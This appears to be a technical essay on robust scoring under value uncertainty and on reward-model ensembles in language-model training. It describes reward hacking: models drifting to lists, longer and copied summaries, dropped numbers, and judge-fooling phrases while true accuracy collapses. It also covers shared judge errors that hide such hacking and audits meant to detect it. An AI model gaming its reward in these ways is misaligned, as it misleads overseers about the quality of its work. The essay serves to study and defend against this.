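Suppose a designer lets the opponent use any value function, but adds to the plan's score a penalty of λ times the square of that function's largest difference in score from the nearest member of the set. The opponent then lowers the score of whichever plan the designer is considering by 1/(2λ), which adds a penalty of 1/(4λ). Because the opponent can do this equally to any plan, every plan ends up 1/(4λ) below its lowest score within the set, and the ranking is the same as under maximin.

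The penalty becomes useful when the designer specifies which errors are likely. If the opponent may move a share c of any member's weight to √z, for a penalty of 2c², then (6, 6, 0) scores 1.699. The plan (4, 4, 4) still scores 2, because it is worth the same under √z as under the planner's original members. This penalty protects open land only because somebody thought to include it. The designer could also have put √z in the set, so the advantage of the penalty is that it can limit √z's influence.

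The other approach is to give each value function on a list a prior weight and penalise the opponent for changing the weights. Relative entropy can again serve as the penalty, because the weights form a probability distribution. The opponent still can't introduce a value function that isn't on the list. Hansen and Sargent describe the corresponding rule for models, but they treat it as a response to doubts about the prior, separate from the fear that every model is wrong.

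If the true value may be missing from the set, a weight also can't be the probability that a function is correct. For the same problem with models, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues suggest reading a model's weight as the probability that it is the best available approximation to the truth. For values, "best" would depend on how the designer measures distance between value functions, and two functions that agree on ordinary budgets can differ widely on extreme ones.

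### A penalised score over value functions

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives a score of this kind for language models, where the uncertain quantity is the reward for an answer. Applied to the planner's problem, it takes value functions v₁ to vₖ with prior weights π₁ to πₖ. The opponent replaces these with weights μ₁ to μₖ, at a price of b times the relative entropy of μ from π. For a fixed plan, write vᵢ for its score under member i, and let

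C = π₁exp(−v₁/b) + … + πₖexp(−vₖ/b)

tᵢ = πᵢexp(−vᵢ/b) / C

The numbers tᵢ are positive and sum to one, so they are also weights. Taking logarithms in the second line and rearranging gives vᵢ = −b log(tᵢ/πᵢ) − b log C. Substituting this into the opponent's total cancels the πs:

Σμᵢvᵢ + bR(μ‖π) = −b log C + bR(μ‖t)

Relative entropy is never negative and is zero only when μ = t. The opponent therefore chooses t, and the plan's score is

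S(p) = −b log C = −b log(prior-weighted mean of exp(−V/b))

where V stands for the plan's uncertain value. Changing both minus signs gives a different formula, b log(prior-weighted mean of exp(V/b)), which the same paper obtains from a Bayesian argument. That version raises a plan's score when members disagree about it, so a designer who wants caution has to get the signs right.

The penalty b works in the opposite direction from λ in the 2025 criterion. There, λ penalises the opponent for leaving the set but not for moving between its members, so a large λ gives maximin. Because b penalises moving weight between members, a very large b makes the opponent leave the prior unchanged, and S is the prior-weighted mean. When b is close to zero, the opponent puts all the weight on the lowest-scoring member, and S is the minimum.

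A simple inequality shows how fast this happens. Since C is at least as large as any one of its terms,

S(p) ≤ vᵢ(p) + b log(1/πᵢ) for every member i

The plan's score C therefore can't exceed its score under any member by more than a margin that depends on that member's prior. For a member with a prior of 0.001, the margin is 6.9b. Unlike a credibility threshold, C also doesn't depend on how finely the designer divides the members. For example, splitting one function into fifteen identical copies that share its prior leaves C unchanged.

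### Why the variance penalty can go too low

For large b, the score can be written as a series:

S = mean − variance/(2b) + κ₃/(6b²) − …

where κ₃ is the average cubed deviation from the mean. Stopping after the second term gives the *variance-penalised score*, a common rule for combining several learned reward models. It equals S exactly if the uncertain value follows a normal distribution.

Because a finite set of value functions doesn't follow a normal distribution, the shortened formula can fall below every member's score. Suppose two equally weighted members score a plan at 1 and 3. The mean is 2 and the variance is 1. At b = 0.25, the exact score is 1.173, but the variance-penalised score is 0, which is lower than any weighting of the members could produce.

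This happens because unusually high scores raise the variance just as unusually low ones do. If the second member's score rises from 3 to 5 and the first stays at 1, the plan is at least as good under both members, but its variance-penalised score drops from 0 to −5. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues run into the same problem with models. With one choice of distance, their criterion becomes a worst-case mean minus a variance penalty, but only for options where improving an outcome never lowers that score.

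*A Unifying Lens* still recommends the variance form as a default for small ensembles of reward models, because the later terms of the series are hard to estimate from a handful of samples. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71% with five samples. A designer who has specified a finite list of value functions and their weights has nothing to estimate and should use the exact formula.

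### A nuisance member at three prices

Suppose the planner gives the member w = 0.5 a prior of 0.999 and the function 0.1√y a prior of 0.001. Under ordinary maximin, 0.1√y would send the whole budget to schooling. The penalised scores of two plans are:

| b | Score of (6, 6, 0) | Score of (0, 12, 0) | Opponent's weight on 0.1√y at (6, 6, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.441 | 1.729 | 0.9% |
| 0.2 | 1.623 | 1.591 | 98% |
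| 0.1 | 0.936 | 1.037 | almost 100% |

The surcharge explains the pattern. The even split is worth only 0.245 under 0.1√y. At b = 1, that member caps the plan's score at 0.245 + 6.908, which is far above any score in the example, so the cap has little effect. At b = 0.1, the cap falls to 0.245 + 0.691 = 0.936, which is the plan's score. The ranking of the two plans reverses at b ≈ 0.19.

The variance-penalised score does not capture this. At b = 0.1, the score for (6, 6, 0) is 2.423, because a member with a prior of 0.001 adds very little variance. So the shortened formula can also be far too optimistic, and the error is greatest when one unlikely member rates an option very low.

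Comparing only two plans understates the nuisance member's influence. At b = 0.2 the even split beats the all-schooling plan, but the best plan is about (1.13, 10.87, 0), with a score of 1.693. The next table gives the best plan for each value of b, and also shows the results when √z replaces 0.1√y with the same prior of 0.001.

| b | Best plan with 0.1√y | True value | Best plan with √z | True value |
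|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5.99, 6.01, 0) | 1.633 | (6.00, 6.00, 0.003) | 1.651 |
| 0.2 | (1.13, 10.87, 0) | 1.454 | (5.29, 5.29, 1.42) | 1.930 |
| 0.1 | (0.0002, 12.00, 0) | 1.160 | (4.74, 4.74, 2.52) | 1.981 |

Any b that neutralises the useless member also neutralises the useful one. At b = 1 the planner is safe from 0.1√y, but open land gets almost nothing. At b = 0.1 the land is fairly safe, but a badly scaled function can take over the budget. The planner still has to put the members on a common scale and ask what concern each one represents.

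In the last two columns, a prior of one in a thousand is enough to protect a concern if b is small. At b = 0.2, the opponent raises the weight on land (√z) from 0.1% to about 21%. The resulting plan is the best plan for a fixed mixture with that weight on land and the rest divided equally between health and schooling. A penalised optimiser therefore still maximises a single composite value, as a maximin optimiser does, and b determines how far that composite can move from the prior.

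### A prior of zero and the choice of b

If a value function has a prior of zero, its term in C is zero at every b, so it cannot influence the plan, however low the penalty is. If every value function with a positive prior ignores land, as in the planner's original set, the planner still spends nothing on land.

The designer must also choose b, which is another way of judging how wide the set should be. If b = 0.1, the inequality for S implies that a member with a prior of 0.001 starts to constrain the plan's score once its own score for the plan is about 0.69 below what the plan would otherwise get. Halving b reduces the surcharge as much as raising the prior from 0.001 to about 0.03. Because b is in units of value, multiplying every member's scores by ten requires multiplying b by ten.

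*A Unifying Lens* sets b equal to another coefficient, which controls how far training may move a language model from its original behaviour. This leaves one fewer coefficient to choose, but the paper acknowledges that the two serve different purposes and need not be equal. A developer could reasonably trust the reward models and still want the language model to stay close to its original behaviour, or distrust them and still be willing to let it move further away.

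Lanzani's *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (2025) analyses a decision-maker who worries less about misspecification when a model has explained past observations well. In the long run, they may behave as if they were maximising expected utility, using maximin or applying the entropy penalty, depending on how quickly unexplained evidence makes them dissatisfied. This approach is sensible for a model of the river, because floods can contradict its predictions, but it would be risky for the planner's values. Her functions fit her records of equal budgets perfectly, so her concern would fade just before she moved to budgets where those functions fail.

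Hansen and Sargent suggest varying the penalty and looking at the worst case each value produces. The planner can tabulate the best plan and the opponent's weights for several values of b. If 0.1√y has 98% of the weight at (6, 6, 0) when b = 0.2, either b is too low for her list of functions or that function shouldn't be on it. If land gets 0.003 units at b = 1, she can ask the townspeople whether a concern they take seriously should count for so little.

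## Using several learned reward models as the set

The planner wrote down her value functions, but nobody can write a formula that scores answers to every question a user might ask. Developers of language models therefore learn value functions from examples. A *reward model* is usually a language model whose last layer has been replaced by one that outputs a single score, and developers train it on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. An *ensemble* is a group of reward models for the same task. Developers can use an ensemble as an admissible set, but they rarely choose its members to represent different concerns, and the members often differ only because training is partly random.

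### How developers build and use an ensemble

The usual training method assumes that people prefer answer a to answer b with probability

1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

and adjusts the reward model r until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves the fit unchanged. Two members could rank all the answers to a prompt identically and still sit five points apart, in which case the lower one would always set the minimum. This is the planner's problem with 0.1√y again. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, deal with it by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

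The easiest way to get several reward models for the set is to fine-tune one pretrained model several times with different random seeds. The seed changes the starting values of the last layer and the order of the training data. It takes more work to repeat the pretraining as well, or to start from models that different companies built.

The developer then combines the members' scores, for example by taking their mean, their minimum, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. There are two common ways to optimise the result. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest combined score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often. It usually penalises the relative entropy between the new behaviour and the *reference policy*, which here is the model's behaviour before this training.

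Developers usually take the minimum separately for each answer, which is stricter than the planner's floor. Suppose one member scores a model's answers to two prompts at 1 and 0, and another scores them at 0 and 1. Both members give the model an average of 0.5, so its floor is 0.5. But the lowest score on each answer is 0, so the average of the minimums is 0. In effect, the developer has added to the set every function that follows one member on some answers and another on the rest.

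### Coste and colleagues on fine-tuning seeds

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of ensembles as a remedy for *over-optimisation* in language models. Over-optimisation occurs when the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. The experimenters used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judgement, which is expensive. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and in one condition the experimenters flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They then trained ensembles of five smaller reward models, with between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters, on the same data with different fine-tuning seeds.

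In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Using the minimum or the variance penalty led to no over-optimisation in either condition, but using the mean did lead to it when the labels were noisy.

Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a penalty for leaving the reference policy, taking the minimum reward or penalising variance reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding that penalty with a small coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without a notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which significantly reduced performance.

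When Coste and colleagues optimised the mean of the ensemble members' scores with noisy labels, the variance among those scores grew about 2.5 times during training. With a variance penalty, it grew by only about 20%. So optimising the mean had moved the language model towards answers that some members overrated and others did not. The ensemble helped because a set can correct this kind of error. Four members did noticeably better than three, but a fifth added little.

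The design favours ensembles in one respect, because flipping labels at random adds noise without giving every reward model the same bias. Human annotators who consistently preferred long answers, for example, might teach every model to favour them.

### Eisenstein and colleagues on pretraining seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues used preferences from human annotators and varied the pretraining too. They pretrained five models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times for each task, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a dialogue, and writing news summaries that are consistent with their source.

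The 25 reward models performed similarly on ordinary test data. For Reddit summaries, the largest ones had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Differences appeared when the models were used to choose answers. When one of them picked the best of 64 summaries, its average score for its own picks was 2.88. The average score for the same picks was 2.63 from models with the same pretraining seed and 2.35 from models with a different one. Models that share their pretraining therefore share part of their error, and an ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed doesn't reveal that part.

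The table compares ensembles of five of the largest reward models. Each figure is the share of prompts on which a bigger reward model scored the chosen answer higher than one from the language model before optimisation.

| Reward used to choose the answer | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Helpful dialogue, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Fine-tuning seeds, minimum | 86.8% | 78.8% |
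| Fine-tuning seeds, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Pretraining seeds, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |
| Pretraining seeds, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |

In reinforcement learning, the bigger model's scores fell under strong optimisation most often with single reward models, and in many cases with fine-tuning ensembles. With pretraining ensembles, the scores fell only when the members were the smallest size.

### The hacks that survived

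Better scores did not mean that the ensembles had solved the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues looked for ways in which the trained language models' answers had drifted far from anything in the preference data, and found five that persisted even with different pretraining seeds:

- In helpful dialogue, about half of the answers became lists. In the preference data, about 8% of answers were lists, among preferred and rejected answers alike.
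- Reddit summaries doubled in length. Annotators had preferred slightly longer summaries, but the preferred ones were still much shorter than those the trained model wrote.
- Reddit summaries also copied more from the post, and the longest match between the two texts doubled in length. The annotators' preference for copying had again been slight.
- News summaries, which training rewarded for factual consistency, became very short.
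- News summaries also dropped their numbers. A summary that leaves out ages, dates and sums of money can't get them wrong, but it also tells the reader less.

All members gave these changes higher scores, so optimising the minimum score would not have prevented them either. An ensemble provides useful protection only if at least one member does not greatly overestimate the true value of the answers that optimisation reaches.

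Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the failure to the limited coverage of the training data. Ensembles tend to express uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but too little far from the training examples, where all members may extrapolate in the same way. Like the example of the planner's functions and open land, this is extremal Goodhart with several proxies instead of one.

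### What a growing ensemble converges to

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove what happens as the number of members grows. They consider the policy that exactly maximises the average reward minus λ times the relative entropy from the reference policy. For a reward r, this policy gives answer y the probability

π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

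where π₀ is the reference policy and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The theorem assumes that:

- the n reward models are independent draws from one distribution, such as repeated training runs with different seeds;
- all rewards, including the true one, are bounded;
- the developer optimises the mean of the n models, called R.

Let r̄ be the average of all the reward models that training could produce. As n grows, the true reward of the policy for R converges to the true reward of the policy for r̄, and the expected gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n.

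The proof has two steps. The first shows that similar rewards lead to policies with similar true reward:

gap ≤ K × (standard deviation of the true reward) × (distance between R and r̄)

The standard deviation and the distance are both measured over answers from the reference policy, and the distance is the root-mean-square difference in score. If all learned rewards lie between −B and B, K is at most exp(2B/λ)/λ. The second step uses independence. Averaging n independent models divides the expected squared distance from r̄ by n, so the distance itself shrinks like 1/√n. (The published proof treats the case where r̄ equals the true reward, but the same steps work for any r̄.)

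If r̄ is the true reward, a large enough ensemble leads to the best policy. If the training process tends to overrate lists, r̄ overrates them too, and adding members brings the policy closer to the one that is best under this biased reward. Suppose lists are worth no more than other answers, but the reward models overrate them by 1 on average. If the reference policy writes lists 8% of the time, the limiting policy writes them 51% of the time when λ is 0.4 and 93% of the time when λ is 0.2. Adding members would reduce the random variation around these figures but would not lower them.

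The rate is less informative than it looks because K can be enormous. With rewards between −1 and 1, K is at most 7.4 when λ = 1, but this bound rises to about 4.9 billion when λ = 0.1. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for a five-member ensemble under strong optimisation. It also assumes that training finds the exact optimum. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-n sampling came close to that optimum but three common training methods fell well short, though their experiments did not include ensembles.

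The theorem does not cover the minimum. As members are added, each answer's minimum score falls towards the lowest score that any training run could give it. This removes the bonus for lists if some runs don't give it, but not if every possible run overrates lists. It also lowers the score of any good answer that an occasional run underrates.

### Experiments from 2026

Using models from different developers has not removed shared errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small language model on school mathematics problems. They used general language models to judge whether each solution was correct, instead of reward models trained on preferences. With a single evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. Averaging the judgements of four evaluators from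 different model families, including the model being trained, made the reward curve smoother, but accuracy still collapsed.

The reward models in a set can also share the opposite error, with every member underrating good answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two language models to answer factual questions or reply "I don't know". The reward was 1 if a judge accepted the answer, 0 if it rejected it, and 0.5 for "I don't know". One strict judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire. After training, Llama-3.1-8B refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known, though none of those questions had appeared in training. When the experimenters blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused.

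A panel of judges did not fix this. When one of four judges from four laboratories rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time. Training on an equally strict majority vote of five judges made the two language models lose 85% and 95% of the capitals of former states they had known. Underrating good answers doesn't break the floor's guarantee, but it makes a system give up something useful. Taking the minimum of the judges' scores would be worse than a vote here, because at any given threshold it rejects every answer that any judge rejects.

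Other work changes how the ensemble is built or used. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the minimum to a method that trains language models directly on preferences. Each trained model implies a reward for every answer, and the method uses the lowest reward across the models. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) train one reward model with eight specialised parts and average the parts into a single network. In tests with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the better versions generally had higher gold scores than four-member ensembles that used the mean, the minimum or a variance penalty, but their scores still declined after reaching a peak. The gold model had learned from the same preference data as the others, so the comparison could miss errors they all share.

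Ensembles therefore remain useful for reducing errors that differ between members, but there is still no good evidence that they remove the errors members share. The language models trained in these 2026 experiments had at most about 8 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how similar the errors of today's largest models would be.

### Which kind of diversity to buy

Adding members has sharply diminishing returns when their errors are correlated. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) gives a formula for m members whose errors have the same variance and the same correlation η with each other. Such an ensemble is as accurate as

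m / (1 + η(m − 1))

members with uncorrelated errors. If η is 0.5, five members are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and no number of members is worth more than 2. If η is 0.2, five members are worth about 2.8. A developer with five members should therefore usually spend money on making their errors less alike before buying a sixth. The correlation has to be between errors, measured on answers whose true quality is known, because good reward models will also agree with each other when they are right.

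Reward models that differ only in their fine-tuning seeds are enough if the main worry is random variation in training, and even separate full models may be unnecessary. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, in *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), put three output layers on one shared model and got gold scores similar to those of three separate reward models. But the three outputs share everything below the last layer, so this design is unlikely to help with errors that come from pretraining. Using different pretraining seeds helps with some of those errors but takes much more compute.

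Varying either kind of seed cannot add information that the preference data lack. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe annotators who compare answers that use a search tool only with each other, and direct answers only with each other. A reward model would fit these data equally well if any constant were added to its scores for all the tool-using answers, so the data do not determine how the two groups compare. A few comparisons between the groups would help more than another reward model.

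A developer can also add a member for a specific concern, as the planner did when she added √z for open land. If answers are turning into lists, adding a member that does not reward formatting may help more than adding several trained from new seeds, even if its scores are inaccurate overall.

### When the minimum does worse than the mean

Suppose five reward models make independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The error of their mean score has standard deviation 0.45σ. Their minimum score is on average 1.16σ too low, and its error has standard deviation 0.67σ. If σ is the same for every answer, the downward shift doesn't affect the ranking, and the minimum is a noisier version of the mean. The minimum has an advantage only when σ is larger for the answers that optimisation would otherwise exploit, because it then lowers those answers' scores more.

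The experiments are consistent with this. The minimum beat the mean when Coste and colleagues used noisy labels and optimised hard, which led individual members to make large errors. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments on Reddit summaries, the minimum did slightly better than the mean with the smallest pretraining-seed members (72.7% against 72.1%) but worse with the largest. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* attributes poor results from small or correlated ensembles to the minimum discarding everything the other members contribute. So the mean is a reasonable default for reward models that are accurate and similar to each other. A developer who expects large individual errors should test the minimum or a variance penalty against the mean, after making sure that the members' scores have a common centre for each prompt.

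### Signs that every member is wrong

Growing disagreement among the reward models during training is a useful warning that the language model is exploiting some of them. Steady agreement doesn't rule out exploitation, because disagreement can't reveal an error that all the reward models share (*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, 2026). To detect a shared error, a developer needs evidence other than the reward models' scores.

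The form of the answers is the simplest thing to track. In the work of Eisenstein and colleagues, length, copying, lists and the use of numbers all moved far outside the range of the preference data, and a short program can count each of them. Stock phrases are another sign. As accuracy collapsed in the mathematics experiment, solutions began to include claims such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

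A second evaluator helps more if it did not learn from the same preferences as the ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues found more reward hacking when they used a general language model as the evaluator than when they used their bigger reward model, probably because the bigger model had trained on the same data as the ensemble.

Known answers, where they exist, are better still. When Rentschler and Roberts gave their evaluator the correct answers to 1% of the training problems, accuracy declined only slightly during long training, and with 10% it stayed stable. A developer who keeps such answers out of training can still use them to check whether accuracy falls while the reward rises.

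Averages can hide a loss confined to one topic. In the experiments by Yue and Vance, the language models stopped naming former capitals, but this did not show in their overall accuracy or abstention rate. Yue and Vance recommend counting refusals separately for each kind of question after training. Before training, a developer can give the judges answers known to be right and count the rejections for each kind of question. If the judges reject most of the right answers of one kind, the trained model will probably stop giving them.

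## Testing whether the true value lies outside the set

The members' scores can show that some member is wrong, but not that any member is right. If two judges disagree about whether an answer is correct, at least one has made a mistake, but if they agree, both may have. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this logic to build an alarm. The alarm counts how often each judge gave each grade, then checks every possible mix of true grades. It goes off if no mix would allow both judges to be right more than half the time on every grade. On 25 comparisons between chatbots, it went off for GPT-4 and a panel of researchers. Such an alarm can't identify which judge fell short, and it stays silent if all the judges make the same mistake.

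The same problem arises when every member leaves out the same value, such as the planner's open land. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* works out how much of an ensemble's error shows up as disagreement among its members.

### Shared error and disagreement

Suppose J judges score the answers that a language model might write to one prompt. Judge j's score for an answer is

rⱼ = q + bⱼ + eⱼ

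where q is the answer's quality, bⱼ is a constant that the judge adds to every answer to this prompt, and eⱼ is an error that varies between answers and averages zero. Write ē for the mean of the judges' errors on an answer. The constants are the same for every answer, so only q and ē affect which answer has the highest mean score.

*Disagreement*, D, is the average squared distance of the judges' scores from their mean. The quality q cancels out of these distances. If the judges also have the same constant,

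D = (e₁² + … + e_J²)/J − ē²

Now suppose each judge's error has variance σ². Averaging both sides over the possible answers and rearranging gives

σ² = variance of ē + average D

So each judge's error variance splits into a part that survives averaging and a part that shows as disagreement. The split depends on the average correlation ρ between the errors of two judges. The variance of the sum of J errors contains J terms of σ² and J(J−1) terms of ρσ², and dividing by J² gives

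variance of ē = σ²(1/J + ρ(J−1)/J)

For five judges with an error variance of 1, the results are:

| Correlation | Variance of the mean's error | Average disagreement | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 2.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |

As the correlation rises, the judges agree more and their mean becomes less accurate. At a correlation of 0.6, a shared component accounts for 0.60 of the 0.68, and adding judges cannot remove it. The other 0.08 comes from the judges' separate errors after averaging.

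Low disagreement can also mean that the judges are good. Five judges with independent errors of variance 0.4 would also have an average disagreement of 0.32, but the error of their mean would have a variance of only 0.08.

Correlations near 0.6 do occur between judges' errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each was right on 91–93% of the pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Adding less capable open-weight judges to a panel of six frontier judges doubled its effective size from 1.9 to 3.8. But the larger panel's majority vote was less accurate than that of the original three (91.5% against 93.3%), so more independent evidence did not guarantee better verdicts.

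*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Their unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Changing the type of judge may not remove this correlation, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors between language models and models built for making decisions.

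### Why the scores can't reveal a shared error

Take any function h that assigns a number to each answer and averages zero. Add h to the quality and subtract it from every judge's error:

(q + h) + bⱼ + (eⱼ − h) = q + bⱼ + eⱼ = rⱼ

Every score stays the same, so everything a designer can calculate from the scores, including their mean, minimum and disagreement, stays the same too. But the quality has changed by h, so the error of the mean has changed from ē to ē − h.

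Suppose every judge scores lists one point above equally informative prose. The scores would be the same whether lists really are one point better or all the judges overrate them by one point. Likewise, the planner's functions would give the same scores in a town whose residents don't care about open land and in one whose residents care about it as much as health. A worst-case rule can't distinguish these cases either, because it uses the same scores as the mean.

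A designer can learn more by assuming something about the errors. In *CARE* (2026), Zhao, Shin and colleagues separate quality from other influences, such as a taste for long answers, by analysing how the judges' scores vary together. They usually treat the strongest shared influence as quality, and they reduced error by up to 26.8% on public benchmarks. If the judges responded more strongly to length than to quality, this rule would identify length as quality. Where the assumption may fail, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of answers that people have rated.

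The assumption is especially doubtful after heavy optimisation, because the remaining candidates may be similar in quality but differ greatly in how well they exploit the judges.

### Why searching harder makes the error costlier

In best-of-n sampling with K answers per prompt, the answer with the highest mean score is likely to have a positive error, because overrated answers are more likely to be selected. *Evaluator Ensembles* gives an upper bound on the average of this error, provided big errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v. Formally, if ē is the error in an answer's mean score, the average of exp(λē) must be at most exp(λ²v/2) for every number λ.

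Let M be the largest of the K errors. For any positive λ,

exp(λ × average of M) ≤ average of exp(λM) ≤ K exp(λ²v/2)

The first step holds because the exponential curve bends upwards, and the second because exp(λM) is one of K positive terms and can't exceed their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives

average of M ≤ (log K)/λ + λv/2

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 log K / v), where it equals √(2v log K). The kept answer's error can't exceed M, so on average its score overstates its quality by at most

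b̄ + √(2v log K)

where b̄ is the judges' average constant. A similar argument shows that its quality is on average at most 2√(2v log K) below that of the best of the K answers. The constant drops out of this second bound because it doesn't affect the choice.

With an error variance of 1 for each judge and no constant, the bounds on overstatement are:

| Judges | K = 1 | K = 32 | K = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
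| Five, correlation 0 | 0 | 1.18 | 1.67 |
| Five, correlation 0.6 | 0 | 2.17 | 3.07 |
| Unlimited number, correlation 0.6 | 0 | 2.04 | 2.88 |

Searching doesn't change the error in any particular answer. It makes it more likely that at least one candidate has a large error, and the selection rule favours that candidate. Suppose one answer in 100 contains a trick that fools every judge. A single draw contains the trick 1% of the time, but a batch of 100 contains it 63% of the time and a batch of 1,000 almost always does. (Limiting the search is a separate remedy.)

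These are upper limits, and typical losses can be much smaller. In simulations with normally distributed errors, the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of its bound, and the average loss of quality never exceeded 12% of its bound. The bounds also hold for a search that adapts to earlier scores, but only if the errors satisfy the same condition throughout. Training a language model against the judges can break that condition by moving the model towards answers that the judges score less reliably.

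### Disagreement as a guide to error

Researchers had evidence that disagreement was a weak guide to error before they had this explanation. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) fine-tuned ensembles from a single pretrained model to predict which of two summaries people would prefer. To measure error exactly, they replaced human labels with another reward model's predictions. They then checked whether the ensemble disagreed more where it was more wrong. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variation in error.

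Gleave and Irving also used disagreement between ensemble members to choose which pairs of summaries people should label. After 4,096 labels, the resulting reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen pairs. They suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they came from the same pretrained model, which fits what Eisenstein and colleagues later found about shared pretraining.

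*Evaluator Ensembles* includes a small test of the same idea, which trained a language model on data from prompts that caused high disagreement. Over three training runs, the average gain over random prompts was 0.023, with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.069, which is too imprecise to show whether there was a benefit. A designer can still use disagreement to find ambiguous cases and errors that differ between judges.

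### Auditing with outside anchors

To measure shared error, a designer needs an *anchor*, an estimate of quality that doesn't come from the judges. An anchor has its own errors. If its value is q + η, where η is random noise with variance τ², then comparing the judges with it gives a mean error of ē − η instead of ē. If the noise is independent of the judges' errors, the measured variance is v + τ².

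Noise in the anchor affects the comparison with every judge equally, so it can't be distinguished from an error the judges share, and it leaves their disagreement unchanged. The mean of the five judges with independent errors has an error variance of 0.2. An anchor with a noise variance of 0.48 would raise the measured error variance to 0.68, the same as for five judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.6. The designer might then discard a good ensemble because the anchor was noisy.

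A second anchor solves this problem if its noise η₂ is independent of the first anchor's noise η₁ and of the judges' errors. The designer multiplies the two measured errors instead of squaring one of them:

(ē − η₁)(ē − η₂) = ē² − ēη₁ − ēη₂ + η₁η₂

The last three terms average zero, which leaves v. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, increasing the noise variance from 0 to 1 moved the one-anchor estimate from 0.621 to 1.626. The two-anchor estimate stayed between 0.621 and 0.623.

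An audit can then proceed as follows.

1. Fix the judges, the rule for combining their scores and the type of prompt in advance. Use separate data to put the judges and anchors on a common scale.
2. For each prompt, draw two answers from the language model that the developer plans to optimise.
3. For each anchor, subtract its score from the judges' mean score on both answers, then take the difference between the two results. This removes any constant that applies to the whole prompt.
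4. Multiply the differences from the two anchors, halve the product and average it over the prompts. The result estimates v.
5. Estimate the average disagreement D from the same answers, again after removing each judge's constant for the prompt. Then v − D/(J−1) estimates the average error covariance between two judges, which is the part that adding similar judges can't remove. For the five judges with a correlation of 0.6, it is 0.68 − 0.32/4 = 0.60.
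6. Insert v in the search bound for the planned number of candidates.

The independence of the anchors matters more than their number. If the judges and one anchor overrate lists by the same amount, the overrating cancels when the designer compares them, and the product in step 4 doesn't reflect it even if the other anchor is perfect. Noise in one anchor can make good judges look bad, but an error that an anchor shares with the judges can hide their bias.

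Weather scientists use three independent measurements in a similar way, in a method called triple collocation. *Distilling deep optical flow stereo methods to retrieve dense three-dimensional wind fields* (2026) applies it to two satellite estimates of wind and readings from weather balloons. The analysis excludes ERA5, a weather record, because it already incorporated balloon readings and one type of satellite estimate, which would have made its error appear close to zero. A language model trained on the judges' verdicts would be a poor anchor for the same reason.

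Random sampling can also miss errors confined to one kind of question. Yue and Vance changed a grader's verdicts from acceptance to rejection on just twelve of 750 training questions, those about capitals of former states, and the trained model's refusals on new questions of that kind rose from 5% to 90%. A random audit of 80 training questions would include only one or two of the twelve, which is another reason to check each kind of question separately. An auditor should also check answers selected by a hard search, because random draws may contain too few of the rare errors that search finds.

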